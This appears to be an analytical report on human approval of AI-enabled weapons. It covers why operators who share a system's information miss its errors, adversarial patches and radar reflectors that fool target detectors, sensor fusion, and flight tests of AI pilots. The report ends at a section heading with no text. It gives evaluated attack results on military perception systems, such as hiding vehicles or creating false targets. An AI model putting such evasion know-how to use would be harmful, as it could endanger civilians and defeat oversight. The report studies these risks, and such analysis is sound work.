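Both defenders and critics of human approval accept parts of the theory that it can fail together with the machine. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) wants to keep a person in the loop, but adds in a footnote that this assumes operators get enough information for an informed decision, "not merely pro forma approval". Michael Santoro, a management professor who considers last-minute approval a poor safeguard, writes in Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* that operators in fast-moving fights face "the same informational constraints as the system".

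### What approval requires

*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: overseers must understand the system, have the power to intervene, control their own actions and have the right intentions. An enemy can attack all four, for example by cutting the overseer's network to remove the power to intervene, using threats to remove self-control, or offering a bribe to change the overseer's intentions. Someone who steals an overseer's login can also issue approvals that look genuine.

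Approval can also help when the person cannot spot the error. If a system needs consent before every shot, an operator who wrongly approves the first may learn of the mistake and refuse the next. Scharre compares this to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. The safeguard works only if the operator learns of the mistake through a reliable channel. INSS's *Losing the Loop* points out that commanders learn the effects of a strike through the same data systems that informed the decision, so they may infer the outcome instead of observing it. If the display shows a destroyed launcher when the strike actually hit a bus, the operator has no reason to refuse the next shot.

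### How much the person shares with the machine

The premise that people see the target only through the system is truer of some systems than others. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The officer and the model use the same camera but interpret its picture differently, so the officer can catch the model's misinterpretation, but not a decoy that also fools people. A fighter pilot who sees a distant contact only as a symbol has no picture to check.

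Scharre recounts a case from the 1999 Kosovo war that complicates the argument further. An American F-15E crew was steering a guided weapon, using a camera in its nose, towards coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and the weapons officer diverted the weapon into an empty field. The crew could see the target only through the weapon's camera, but they caught the error because it lay in the coordinates and the camera was unaffected. Catching a fault therefore depends on whether the person has a source of information that the fault has not affected.

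An operator can sometimes use general knowledge to catch a machine's error. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. In 1979, a training tape left in a computer made American officers believe that a Soviet attack had begun, until early warning radars showed otherwise. General knowledge works best against implausible errors, and an enemy planning a deception will try to make it plausible.

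Asking the system to explain itself may not provide an independent check on its output. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025) warns that AI often generates the explanations users see, and that these explanations can hide faulty logic.

### Independent sensors, other crews and procedures

The usual reply is that no weapon operates alone. A second aircraft can look at the target with a different kind of camera, a controller can ask who else is flying in the area, and a rule can forbid firing into a corridor that friendly aircraft use. CNA's 2018 report *AI and Autonomy in War* argues more generally that common fears about military AI overlook the larger process within which armed forces use weapons, and that the feared problems pose little real risk of civilian casualties and fratricide.

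The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases, combines such checks. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and marks the sky around them as a no-fire sector. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way. Scharre considers this close to the best arrangement, since the computer tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could and the person can react to situations the designers did not foresee. The operator's check adds less, though, if the operator's only evidence comes from the same radars the computer uses.

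Checks that look independent can also fail together from one hidden cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The Fukushima nuclear plant had protection against earthquakes, floods and power cuts, but in 2011 a single earthquake cut the grid supply and caused a tsunami that disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. In air defence, two batteries that appear to confirm each other may be repeating one false track from a third. Investigations of air defence systems that fired on the wrong aircraft have found that several safeguards failed in the same incident, though not always from one cause.

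*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such connections before a system enters service. Analysts draw what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, mark every point where one passes information to the other, and list how each exchange could fail. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an invented example, software recommends a landing order that an air traffic controller cannot understand in time. After a few such episodes, the controller may start to ignore the software or accept its advice without understanding it. Analysts can use the method to find a dependence, but not to estimate how often it will cause harm.

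### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much independent information helps a reviewer. An air defence system makes 1,000 hostile identifications, of which 5 per cent are wrong. A reviewer with independent information stops 80 per cent of the errors, while a reviewer without it stops 20 per cent. An attack then raises the error rate to 30 per cent. In each case, the number of errors that get past the reviewer is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of identifications, *e* the error rate and *c* the reviewer's catch rate.

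| Illustrative case | Wrong identifications | Errors that pass the reviewer with independent information | Errors that pass the reviewer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, 5% wrong | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Under attack, 30% wrong | 300 | 60 | 240 |

The reviewer without independent information approves four times as many errors in both rows, but the difference grows from 30 wrong approvals before the attack to 180 after it. Even the reviewer with independent information approves more errors after the attack than the other reviewer did before it.

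The table assumes that the attack leaves both catch rates unchanged, but the shared-information argument is a reason to doubt this. If the same deception cut the second reviewer's catch rate from 20 to 5 per cent, 285 errors would pass. The rate could also rise, because a reviewer who notices a sudden increase in hostile aircraft may become suspicious.

A catch rate also means little without the rate of wrong refusals. Someone who rejected every fifth identification without looking would stop about 20 per cent of the errors, like the second reviewer. In normal conditions, that person would also reject about 190 of the 950 correct identifications, thereby letting real attackers through.

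### Less time and more machines

Good information helps operators only if they have time to examine it. If checking an approval request takes 20 seconds, one person can check three a minute. If the system sends five a minute, 20 are waiting after ten minutes, and some concern missiles that have already landed. The crew cannot slow the requests, because their rate depends on how fast the enemy attacks.

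Hill and Gerras, in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay for the US Army War College, expect people in this position to improvise, and say they may approve recommendations in batches, accept them without proper scrutiny or change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them. A human is still officially in the loop, but the machine makes most of the decisions. The essay quotes an Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system that recommended people in Gaza as bombing targets. The officer spent about 20 seconds on each target and reported having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This is one user's account, but it suggests that the number of targets can create this pressure even when there is no incoming missile.

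Uncrewed wingmen create a version of the same problem. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that more numerous and sophisticated aircraft will demand more of the person directing them, who may come to look like a "temporal bottleneck". With two wingmen per fighter, the ratio the US Air Force was planning for in 2023, a pilot has at most 30 seconds of each minute for each drone, and less once flying is taken into account. The delay is also easier to see than the benefit, because every approval takes a few seconds, while a commander may go months without seeing one prevent a mistake.

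When Scharre wrote in 2016, teams of people and chess programs could outplay either alone, but with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and might introduce errors. Scharre expected this time limit to rise as programs improved, until people added nothing however long they had. Chess differs from air operations, though, because players see the whole board and nobody feeds the program false positions.

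*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) recommends sending a sample of routine cases to a person, even when the software could handle them, to keep operators from approving outputs without checking them. The paper presents its central claim, that data about the working environment can predict when human review will deteriorate, as a hypothesis still to be tested. Experiments on people who supervise or take advice from machines offer firmer evidence on over-reliance. Sampling should keep operators alert, but even an alert operator cannot detect a well-made deception without independent information.

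### Radio links and recall

A weapon that needs a radio link can be cut off from its operator. Designers can avoid this by building a weapon that needs no link, but then the operator cannot call it back, so some risk remains with either design.

Scharre distinguishes three rules for what an armed aircraft may do when its communications link fails. A "fail-safe" aircraft may attack only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets without human approval. Jamming a fail-safe aircraft prevents it from attacking anything new, which may be all the enemy wants, while a jammed fail-deadly aircraft can go on attacking unsupervised. Scharre accepts that the fail-deadly rule may sometimes carry less risk for friendly forces, for example if they would otherwise be undefended.

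Scharre calls removing the link to keep hackers out "a strange choice", because malware can still enter during maintenance and the owner gives up any chance of regaining control. The case for doing without a link is stronger where jamming is constant, and Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian companies that sell modules for terminal guidance.

Limiting a weapon's flight time and search area reduces the harm it can do when its operator can no longer recall it. The American HARM missile and Harpy both home in on radars, but HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. Harpy therefore has over thirty times as long to hit the wrong target, and the operator may be unable to recall it if a ceasefire begins or friendly troops move into the area.

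For larger drones, Scharre suggests a short-range, jam-resistant link to a person in a nearby aircraft who approves targets. This is essentially the arrangement between a fighter pilot and an uncrewed wingman. Scharre thinks such a link could carry a picture of the target and its surroundings, which would give the pilot more to go on than a symbol would. Partial jamming could remove that advantage without cutting contact, since a weakened link might still transmit the pilot's approval when it is too slow to carry the picture.

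### One flaw in a whole fleet

Scharre's main worry is that a flaw in shared software can affect every weapon at once and could cause fratricide on a scale that individual human errors would not. People make mistakes in their own ways, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment.

The average number of mistakes can conceal this danger. Take 100 munitions, each with a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target. If their errors are independent, the average is one wrong strike, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If a single shared flaw causes all the errors, there is a 99 per cent chance of no wrong strikes and a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. The average is still one. (Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes.)

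Ordinary software has failed in a similar way on crewed aircraft. According to a retired general whom Scharre cites, the computers of eight F-22s shut down as the fighters crossed the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

The harm a flaw does also depends on how quickly someone can stop it. A launcher that fires every ten seconds will fire six times if its supervisor needs a minute to notice the problem and switch it off. Twenty launchers with the same flaw will fire 120 times. Harpy can hit only one wrong radar, but a reusable drone that chose its own targets could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

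Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where failures spread too quickly for anyone to intervene. Human approval slows that spread. But the theory gives no accident rate, and a commander need not worry much about an accident that is inevitable only over a thousand years. Scharre acknowledges that careful organisations can achieve good safety records. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many different armed forces could maintain such standards for autonomous weapons, which seems right, particularly if they have to update the software every few weeks.

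Human approval protects a fleet from a shared flaw only to the extent that the operators giving it do not all depend on the flawed system. Operators who would make different mistakes if each had their own view of the battlefield may well make the same mistake when they all read the same false label.

### Tired people and consistent machines

The opposing argument is that people may perform worse than the machines they supervise. They get tired and frightened, and some commit atrocities. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Scharre cites, argued in 2015 that armed robots could reduce civilian casualties. Scharre does not deny that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but its worst failures can still be more severe.

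Santoro imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van, and who judge each van by its movements, its timing and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that if the situation is too unusual for the model, a frightened person with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. Wood and Rebera believe that people notice things no one can reduce to rules, and that a system could correctly identify an enemy soldier while missing a good reason not to attack. Their appeal to rules is weaker than it looks, because trained models also use criteria that nobody wrote down. Their better point is that no training set can include everything that might bear on a decision to kill.

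Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a carrier catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But catapult launches are much alike, and no enemy is trying to cause a computer error. The example supports automating a well-understood manoeuvre more than trusting a machine to identify a disguised target.

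Santoro proposes that commanders decide in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of second-guessing individual shots. This would relieve operators of decisions they have no time to make, but the shared-information problem would remain, because a successful deception can leave the system's own records looking normal. Operators would still need evidence from outside the system, such as a report from troops on the ground that the supposed launcher was a bus.

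## Laboratory and field experiments on deceiving machine vision

Operators need such outside evidence more when an enemy can easily fool the machine. Researchers have studied how easily image recognition can be fooled by attacking models on a computer and, much less often, by printing patterns, fixing them to cars and filming the cars from the air. The attacks appear far more effective in the computer tests than in the outdoor ones.

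### How small changes mislead a model

A simple model shows why an evasion attack can succeed with a faint change to an image. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, green and blue value. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raise the rest by 0.03. This reduces the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02.

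Real image models have many layers, but an attacker with a copy of one can still calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value to mislead it. Without a copy, the attacker has to guess, usually with the help of a substitute model. An attack designed on the substitute often works on the target too, because models trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features.

Attackers on the ground cannot change individual pixels in an enemy's camera, so outdoors they use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that disrupts detection of the object it is attached to or lies beside. Designers search for a pattern that lowers the model's detection score on average across many simulated views. These patches are usually colourful, and an operator watching the same video can still recognise a car with a strange board on its roof.

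### What an attacker gains from knowing the model

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this an enemy could do in practice. They imagined an enemy hiding a valuable vehicle from American surveillance, in which software searches photographs, radar images and intercepted signals, and people check whatever it flags. These reviewers are not shown vehicles the software misses, so human approval gives no protection against hiding.

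The team first measured how much inside knowledge of a network helps an attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, including cars, ships and dogs. The network labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. The team then simulated attacks on it by five different attackers.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
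|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the least informed attacker left the model almost useless, with an accuracy of 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among ten labels. However, the test favoured that attacker, who could alter every pixel and had trained the substitute on pictures from the same rather uniform collection. When the team slightly blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the model's accuracy under attack rose only to 20 per cent. An army trying to copy the recogniser in a foreign munition would have much worse training material than this.

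Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences. The first divided the training data among three models, so that the defender could swap in a spare if an enemy stole the first model. With a third of the data each, the models scored only 10 to 12 per cent against the uninformed attacker, worse than the single model trained on everything. The second defence shuffled the pixels of every image in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but it also cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent.

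### A Jeep in the desert

For the outdoor trial, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They used three detectors, models that find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them, and assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of all three. When they added patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero.

Printed patches had much less effect. At a height of about 100 feet, they made the software misplace its boxes and, in some frames, treat the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

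The detectors were poorly suited to the trial. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been designed for deserts, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The trial shows a large gap between digital and printed attacks, but these problems make it only a rough guide to the gap's size.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding something from distant surveillance would plausibly take patches at least the size of football fields. That follows only if the picture gets coarser with distance. A powerful lens can put as many pixels on a Jeep from ten kilometres as a drone's camera does from 30 metres, and it would then resolve the patch too. The defender's advantage is instead that a patch on a vehicle is smaller than the vehicle, so at some resolutions the vehicle is recognisable while the pattern is a blur. The team's advice to run detectors on copies of the picture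 at several scales makes good use of this, though they did not report testing it.

They argue more broadly that an enemy usually has cheaper options than attacking the AI. In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, added static cut accuracy from 82 to 56 per cent, while a mathematically optimised attack cut it only to 70. The comparison was not quite fair, because the optimised attack came from research on fooling transcription software. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers who published them had picked their best examples.

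### One detection every 3.3 seconds

A calculation in the RAND report suggests that a patch is unlikely to hide a moving vehicle for long. If the patch works on 99 per cent of video frames, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame in a hundred on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. The chance that the vehicle stays hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames, is 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues thought these detections would be enough for a clever program to follow the vehicle.

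The result holds only if errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as an endnote states. But two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene from the same angle and in the same light, so if the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. The table compares three possibilities, all with the same 99 per cent success rate.

| How the patch's success varies | Average wait for a detection | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
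|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 3.3 seconds | Practically zero |
| Once every two seconds, with all 60 frames alike | About 200 seconds | 74% |
| Once per flight, with all frames alike | Usually no detection at all | 99% |

Real flights probably fall somewhere between the first and last rows. A success rate per frame therefore cannot show how long a vehicle will stay hidden. Researchers would have to report how long the detector goes without finding it.

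An isolated detection may not be much use either. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. If the detector raises a false alarm in one frame in a hundred, false detections will be as common as true ones, and the program has to identify which ones are of the car.

### Printed patches at greater heights

Other researchers have found that printed patches can work from greater heights. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed three cars from a balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres, about twice the height at which the RAND patches stopped working. The attacker again had full knowledge of the detector, a fast, widely used model called YOLOv3. The patches reduced the detector's average confidence that a car was present to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level.

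A detector normally reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold, which was 0.5 in this study. At the lower end of these figures, a car that usually scores 0.9 would score about 0.2 and go undetected, but at the upper end it would score nearly 0.7 and still be detected. In the car park, confidence fell to 21 per cent of normal for a blue car in the shade but only to 75 per cent for a white car in the sun. Differences this large suggest that a patch tends to keep working, or keep failing, while the car and the light stay the same, which is evidence against the independence on which the 3.3-second figure depends.

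Some of the effect may not come from the optimised pattern. In computer tests by Du and colleagues, patches with random patterns cut confidence by 22 to 51 per cent. They did not test printed random patches outdoors, so it is unclear how much of the outdoor reduction came from the optimised pattern and how much from clutter on or around the car.

Woo and Lee (2026) ran new computer tests on the same problem in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it makes more false reports. An optimised patch on the roof cut the score from 56 to 6 per cent, and a random one cut it to 20 per cent. The paper's figures for printed patches are identical to those of Du and colleagues, so they should not count as a second field trial.

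In computer tests, patches laid around a car reduced confidence by up to 86 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for patches on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patches generally did better. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors of position and changes of viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground, whereas one on the roof moves with the car. An air force that relied only on computer tests could prepare for the wrong attack.

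The most important newer trial is reported in *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The team designed a single printed board to fool both ordinary and thermal cameras. Colours absorb different amounts of sunlight, so a pattern of colours also becomes a pattern of warm and cool areas. Using drones with both types of camera, the team reported that boards on car roofs worked from about 10 to 100 metres away, roughly three times the height limit in the RAND trial. They also tested the boards outdoors against detectors that the boards had not been designed to fool.

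The outdoor evidence is mainly example pictures and stated ranges, with no full count of successes and failures. The boards stopped working reliably when the car was turned too far from the camera. The thermal pattern depends on sunlight, so it should fade at night.

These trials weaken the RAND conclusion at close range but do not overturn it for distant surveillance, because none of them went beyond about 100 metres. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real conditions, and that ordinary hacking is often more practical for someone who already has access. But it cites the RAND report for the first point, so it adds little independent support.

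### A munition's last hundred metres

A munition that dives onto its target has to pass through the distances at which printed patches have worked, and the patch grows larger in its camera as it approaches. A surveillance aircraft can stay far enough away for the patch to blur.

A loitering munition also has less time to detect a target than a surveillance aircraft. At 50 metres a second, it covers its last 100 metres in two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second. If a patch prevents detection in 99 per cent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. If all 60 frames share the same outcome, the chance is 1 per cent. The calculation is therefore much less reassuring for a munition than for a surveillance aircraft.

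Even so, a patch might not save the target, because by this stage the munition may have locked on to an object that it or an operator selected earlier. Following a known object from frame to frame is a different task from finding one, and a munition that loses its target might still hit the target's last detected position. An experiment would need to test the tracker and the steering together, but the RAND trial tested neither. Patches are least dangerous when a person is watching the video, but there may be no one watching if the radio link has failed.

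Zhang and colleagues also left out attacks that create false targets, which armies have long done with decoys. For a weapon, detecting a false target is a more serious error than missing a real one. A patch that hides a launcher prevents a strike on it, but one that made a bus look like a launcher could get the passengers killed. The finding that hiding is difficult does not show that creating false targets is equally difficult.

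### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's or satellite's path into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. Paint has little effect on it, so to deceive it researchers study metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in the picture.

The RAND team trained a detector on images of ten types of military vehicle set into larger radar scenes, then added simulated reflectors. With reflectors on the vehicles, mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no measurable effect. After the team retrained the detector on images that included reflectors, it scored 56 per cent on vehicles that carried them.

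Retraining therefore removed almost all the damage, but only against an attack the defender already knew about and could reproduce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to hide objects are hard to notice. They also point out that reflectors are conspicuous, so a cluster of bright spots might lead the defender to send an aircraft with a camera.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), which the US Air Force helped to fund, simulated a more careful attacker who chooses where to put the reflectors without knowing which direction the radar signal will come from. These arrangements fooled one recognition model in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for randomly arranged reflectors. When the attacker knew the direction, the rate reached 99 per cent. The weak effect of random placement in the RAND test is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could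 do.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar imaging system. Their simulation leaves out shadows and repeated reflections between the vehicle and the metal reflectors, and it assumes precise placement. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, someone may have to rearrange the reflectors. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, describe an attack that resembles electronic jamming and claim only "strong potential for physical realization". RAND's doubts about radar attacks and the newer claims of success therefore both still need field testing.

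A human reviewer is also less help with radar images than with video. Lemeire and colleagues note that few people can interpret radar images without special training. The defender is therefore likely to rely on software, and the attacker has less need to be subtle.

### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues put much of their confidence in sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors. They argued that existing attacks worked on only one type of sensor. A printed patch, for example, would not fool a radar. The example is sound, but the general claim was already out of date. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers used 3D-printed objects to simultaneously fool a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In 2024 another group attacked a camera, a lidar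 and a radar with a single object.

A second sensor protects against an attacker who ignores it. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that patterns designed for ordinary cameras are ineffective against thermal ones. In the Chinese trial's computer tests on drone images, a patch that Long and colleagues designed without modelling its heat pattern hid 41 per cent of vehicles from a standard detector in visible light and 21 per cent in infrared. When they modelled the heat as well, the figures rose to 69 and 74 per cent.

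They reported the two bands separately and did not give the share of vehicles hidden from both cameras, which is the figure that matters most for fusion. If a patch hides 69 per cent of vehicles from one camera and 74 per cent from the other, that share could be anywhere from 43 to 69 per cent. A system that reported a vehicle whenever either camera detected it would still miss those vehicles.

Thermal attacks also have practical limits. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that early versions used light bulbs or heating films, which need a power supply and careful control, and that later methods do not fully combine wide applicability with resistance to bending and movement. Even so, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that its research group first fooled infrared detectors with a board of bulbs and later attacked infrared and visible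 detectors together.

Fusion can also fail when an attacker interferes with only one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with a radar. They simulated eight disturbances to the camera, such as blur and lens distortion, and three to the radar, always leaving the other sensor undisturbed. Moderate camera disturbances severely reduced performance, while the radar disturbances did less harm. The systems relied heavily on the detail in the camera's picture, and a working radar could not make up for losing it. The team concluded that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness".

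RAND's case study covers a crash in March 2018, when a test car with Uber's self-driving system killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and nobody was attacking it. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Zhang and colleagues concluded that several sensors can fail on the same unusual case, so a simple majority vote among them may also fail. They recommended that systems keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

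The rule for combining sensor reports also determines which mistakes become more likely. In a hypothetical system, three sensors each detect a real target 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 2 per cent of the time, with independent errors. An enemy can make one sensor either miss a real target or report one that is not there.

| The system reports a target when | Real target found, no attack | Real target found, one sensor blinded | False target accepted after one sensor is fooled |
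|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 99.9% | 99% | 100% |
| At least two detect it | 97% | 81% | 4% |
| All three detect it | 73% | 0% | 0.04% |

The rule that makes objects hardest to hide is also the most vulnerable to false targets. The middle rule's detection rate falls to zero when an object blinds two sensors at once, so it is a weaker compromise than it looks.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found that only a few examined fusion, the combining of data from several sensors, with little testing in real conditions. In their own simulation, coordinated attacks on two sensors created a convincing object that did not exist. They excluded drones because these often carry different and sometimes simpler sensors, so the results may not transfer to aircraft.

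Surveillance software can report anything that a single sensor detects, provided people have time to check for false alarms. A munition that attacks without further approval lacks that check, so relying on a single sensor is too risky. Requiring a camera and a thermal sensor to agree before it strikes reduces the risk of hitting a bus by mistake, but it also lets a launcher's crew escape by fooling either sensor.

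## Simulations and flight tests of AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen

Unlike an attack on a recognition model, which produces a wrong label, an attack on the software that flies an aircraft produces a wrong manoeuvre, perhaps within a second and with other aircraft close by. Since 2022, air forces and manufacturers have flown AI controllers on real jets, mostly in tests where nobody tried to mislead the software. Researchers who try to mislead such controllers work mainly in simulation, with far simpler craft.

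### How a controller learns to fight

In reinforcement learning, the controller is a function called a policy. It takes in information such as both aircraft's positions and speeds and assigns a probability to each possible action. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward by a fraction of a second and calculates a reward using a rule that engineers wrote. The rule might add a point for every second the aircraft's nose points at the opponent, deduct a point for every second it is in the opponent's sights, and deduct 100 for hitting the ground.

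Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ *rₜ*], where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After a batch of fights, the training program compares the rewards that followed each action with those it had predicted for that situation, then changes θ to make the better-than-expected actions more probable. Over millions of fights, often against earlier copies of itself, the policy can develop tactics its designers never considered.

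The discount factor γ affects how far ahead the controller plans. If the controller acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its value, and one a minute away for about 0.2 per cent. The controller therefore has almost no reason to save fuel or avoid a trap a minute ahead. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight of a reward a minute away to 55 per cent, but learning becomes slower and less stable because it is harder to tell which of the 600 actions led to the reward.

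### From the simulator to the air

A policy learns tactics that win in the simulator, even if they work only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulated aircraft turns slightly too tightly, training will favour tactics that depend on the extra turn. Small delays missing from the simulator matter too. If real sensors and computers add a delay of 0.2 seconds, an opponent crossing the nose at 250 metres a second, 1,000 metres away, moves 50 metres in that time. This changes its bearing by nearly three degrees, so a gun that has to point within one degree would miss.

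Engineers commonly train a policy in many versions of the simulator, with different weights, winds and delays, so that it cannot depend on one exact set of values. This sacrifices some performance, since a policy that has to work in every version may fly more cautiously in each. Engineers can also correct the simulator with measurements from real flights.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a small racing drone called Swift in simulation, flew it, modelled how the flights differed from the simulation, and trained it again with those differences included. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. This is good evidence that skill learned in simulation can transfer to real flight when engineers can measure the differences between the two. But Swift knew the course, and its vision system relied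 on the surroundings looking as they had during training. Engineers cannot measure an enemy's tactics and jamming in the same way before a war.

### DARPA's dogfights

In August 2020, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16s against one another at close range, armed only with guns. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator favoured the software by giving it the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do. The program also got many of its shots in head-on passes that pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The trials included no jamming or false data, and because no real aircraft flew, nobody had to be ready to take over.

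DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought a piloted F-16. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, calls this the first dogfight between a human and an AI. According to DARPA, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

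DARPA did not announce who won, and it described no jamming or deception. It reported that engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Correcting software quickly between flights is a strength of the programme, but it means the flights did not repeatedly test one finished product.

In May 2024 the AI-controlled X-62A carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour while it pursued a crewed jet, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight is weak evidence for that, because the jet to be chased had already been identified, and many of the mistakes that kill the wrong people happen when a system identifies a target.

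### Centaur in a Gripen

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, European companies tested an AI pilot in simulated combat beyond visual range. Helsing's AI agent Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter three times. In this kind of combat, the aircraft are tens of kilometres apart, and it is hard to decide from incomplete sensor data when to approach, fire and turn away. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire, while a safety pilot on board could take back control.

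On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D with its own pilot. Saab, which makes the Gripen, reported that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles and also switched off command-and-control data. Switching off the data resembled one effect of jamming, because Centaur had to continue with less information, but it did not test spoofing. Saab's announcement did not say how many engagements Centaur won or lost, so the trial is stronger evidence that Centaur could fly this kind of engagement than of how it compares with a pilot.

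### Live sensors and safety limits

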